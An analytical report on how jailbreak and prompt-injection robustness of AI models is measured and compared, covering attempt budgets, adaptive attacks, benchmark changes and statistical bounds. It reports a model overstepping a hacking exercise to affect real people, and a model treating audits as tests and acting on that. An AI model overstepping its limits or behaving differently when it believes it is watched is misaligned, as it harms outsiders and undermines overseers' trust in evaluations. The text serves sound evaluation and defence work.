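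Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact task, and repeated attempts may expose them, so 56.87% is not a good estimate of the risk to an ordinary user. These differences from real attacks don't help determine whether Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 is more robust.

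### Which model answered, and with what settings

Most of the answers in Fable 5.1's coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags it as related to hacking, which happened to 95% of requests in the first coding test and about 64% in the second. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none were on the 369 requests in the first test or the 2,826 in the second that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

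Including these handovers makes sense for measuring what users experience, but it makes the results hard to compare with older figures. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's June card, the coding attack succeeded on 0.41% of attempts against Fable 5. The September figure is 9.70%, with Opus 4.8 answering 99% of the requests. The handovers can't explain the whole rise, because the rate for Opus 4.8 in June was 2.09%. The attacker or some setting probably changed too.

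Gray Swan found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default in Anthropic's interface had changed. In the corrected results for the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5's rate is 40.30% without thinking and 19.47% with it, so the wrong label could hide a difference of about 21 points.

The Gray Swan benchmark also changed. The news site The Decoder reported in July that the attack success rate on Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%. In September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Fable 5.1's September rate was 1.0%, about a fifth of Opus 5's rate on the same attacks. It is half of Opus 5's July rate, but that comparison uses different sets of attacks.

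A comparison can be unfair even when every model faces the same attacks. Attackers in the public competitions tailored their attacks to the models they were targeting, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of its comparison. This removes one bias, but none of the remaining models were tested against attacks tailored to them.

### Results from OpenAI and Google

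In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI says it is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and internal and external red teaming. To check a comparison like this, an outsider would need to know both models' attack success rates, which attacks were used and how many attempts were allowed.

A reported rate is also ambiguous if the number of attempts isn't given. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks that tried to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones hidden in outside content. If the 97.13% figure is for single attempts, the success rate for indirect attacks is 2.87%. The share that succeed at least once in ten independent attempts could be anywhere from about 3% to about 25%, depending on how the chance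 of success is spread across the attacks.

OpenAI's choice of requests can make its figures hard to compare with other people's. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the StrongREJECT requests that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. The remaining requests separate the models better, but attacks will normally succeed more often on them than on the full set. OpenAI also investigated a drop in GPT-5.2 Instant's score and traced some of the errors to the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, which is why it trained a stronger automated attacker.

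Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives some internal safety results as percentage-point changes from an earlier model, and states that they come from automated evaluations, not red teaming. A two-point fall in the failure rate could be from 3% to 1%, which removes two thirds of the failures, or from 40% to 38%, which removes a twentieth.

### Government tests of repeated and adaptive attacks

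The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, separately measured the effects of more attempts and of better attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The researchers tried to make the agent do five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

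If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Even with a 10% chance, about 93% would have. About a fifth of the attacks must therefore have had very little chance of working, however often the attacker tried. CAISI also found large differences between the five tasks and warned that an average gives equal weight to a harmless email and the theft of a user's files.

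Better attacks made a bigger difference. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on the rest. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. Because the test tasks were separate, this gain doesn't come from picking whichever attack happened to do best on them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

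Later models show a similar pattern with repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% after a hundred. For Claude Opus 4.6, a coding test alone would have been a poor guide to safety when the model controlled a computer through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that the model resisted all 200 attempts in the coding test without safeguards, but attacks through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200.

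CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later study with UK AISI and Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Successful attacks on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Anthropic's browser test reuses attacks found on an older model, so if the newer models are more robust, the test probably understates what someone could achieve by attacking them directly.

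Repeated runs also matter when nobody is attacking the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that UK AISI ran 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a single run would have missed the problem 79% of the time, and five runs 31% of the time.

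### The MLCommons method

MLCommons tries to make results comparable by fixing most of the choices in advance. In the draft version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, it first gives each text model 1,200 ordinary prompts from twelve risk categories, then tests the model under attack. A tuned ensemble of safety models, taken from MLCommons' general safety benchmark, judges the responses. Both stages use the same criteria, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*.

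Using the same judge in both stages removes one difference between them, but the judge may still make different errors in each, for example if an attack turns the answers into stories.

MLCommons's main result is the "Resilience Gap", the fall in a model's safety score under attack. All 39 models it tested scored worse under attack. The gap can be misleading on its own. For example, if attacks raise one model's share of unsafe answers from 40% to 45% and another's from 5% to 15%, the first model has the smaller gap but gives three times as many unsafe answers under attack.

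If 10% of answers to the 1,200 baseline prompts are unsafe, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points overall. For each risk category, it is about six points if the prompts are evenly divided. These margins don't include the judge's errors.

In February 2026, MLCommons released a revised method built around a taxonomy. According to Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026), the method was meant to address results that other organizations can't reproduce, results that are hard to defend to auditors and regulators, and labels that change from run to run. A fixed procedure should help with all three problems. However, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results without naming the systems, so nobody can use them to check a developer's claim about a particular model.

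### What zero successes can show

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the binomial limit that Scholten and colleagues applied to repeated refusals puts the chance of success per attempt below 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a large number of attempts *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Lowering the limit to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, all failed, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

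When no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is weaker if the attempts are related. With Anthropic's full browser safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If those 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 0.27% per attempt. But without safeguards, all 29 successes fell in just ten scenarios, whereas they would have been spread over about 26 if every attempt had the same chance of success. Counting the 110 scenarios instead is safer, and gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed in a new scenario of the same kind.

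A judge that misses harmful answers weakens the limit further. If it catches only half of them, the true rate of harmful answers could be nearly 2% even when none of 300 answers is flagged.

Above all, *p* is an average over the attacks that the tester might have drawn. If one prompt in a collection of 10,000 always works and the others never do, a random draw succeeds 0.01% of the time, and 300 draws would miss the working prompt 97% of the time. The 1% limit would be correct, but an attacker who found that prompt would succeed every time. A stronger search looks for such prompts instead of drawing at random, and a new attack may use prompts outside the collection, so the 300 failures can't put a limit on the success rate of either.

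The fixed AgentDojo attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in about 80 scenarios, which puts an upper limit of 3.7% on its success rate. The search by Nasr and colleagues broke 75% of the same scenarios. PromptArmor, a security company, presents its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a claim in which it has a commercial interest. If the claim is true, earlier tests that found no successful attacks on that model did not rule out a weakness that a different attack could find.

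### Three claims and the evidence they need

The claim "This attack succeeded 5% of the time" describes a test, so supporting it mostly requires a full record of the set-up, including the safeguards and the attempt budget, and a judge that people have checked. Extending the claim to similar requests also requires an interval, and extending it to new runs of the attack requires repeated searches. Anthropic's coding results come close to meeting this standard, apart from the judge, the temperature and the intervals.

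To claim that one model is safer than another, a tester has to meet the conditions for comparing any two success rates and also choose the attacks fairly. The tester should spend similar effort on adapting attacks to each model, because giving both the same fixed attacks is unfair if one developer may have trained its model against them. The tester should also check whether the ranking holds against a stronger attacker.

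For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This approach is promising because cost takes account of the number of attempts, which a single success rate doesn't. But each figure is based on the cheapest method the testers found, so a new attack can lower it and change the models' ranking.

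An attack success rate alone can't show that a model is safe to deploy. Safety also depends on what a successful attack makes possible, how many people will try, and whether the developer would notice. A 1% success rate may be tolerable for rude jokes but unacceptable for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's staff checked the severity of the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, which is useful evidence that the success rate doesn't provide.

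The developer also needs reason to think that the model behaves the same way outside tests. In 43% of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026), who cites this figure from the model's card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audit looks for misconduct in general and doesn't measure how often jailbreaks succeed, so the 43% can't be used to correct an attack success rate. It does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about the company's alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish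 reliability across settings".

A high attack success rate doesn't necessarily rule out releasing a model either. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, which could justify releasing a model that a persistent attacker can break. To support this argument, a developer would also have to measure detection, for example by having a red team attack the live service and recording how many attempts the team makes before someone stops it.
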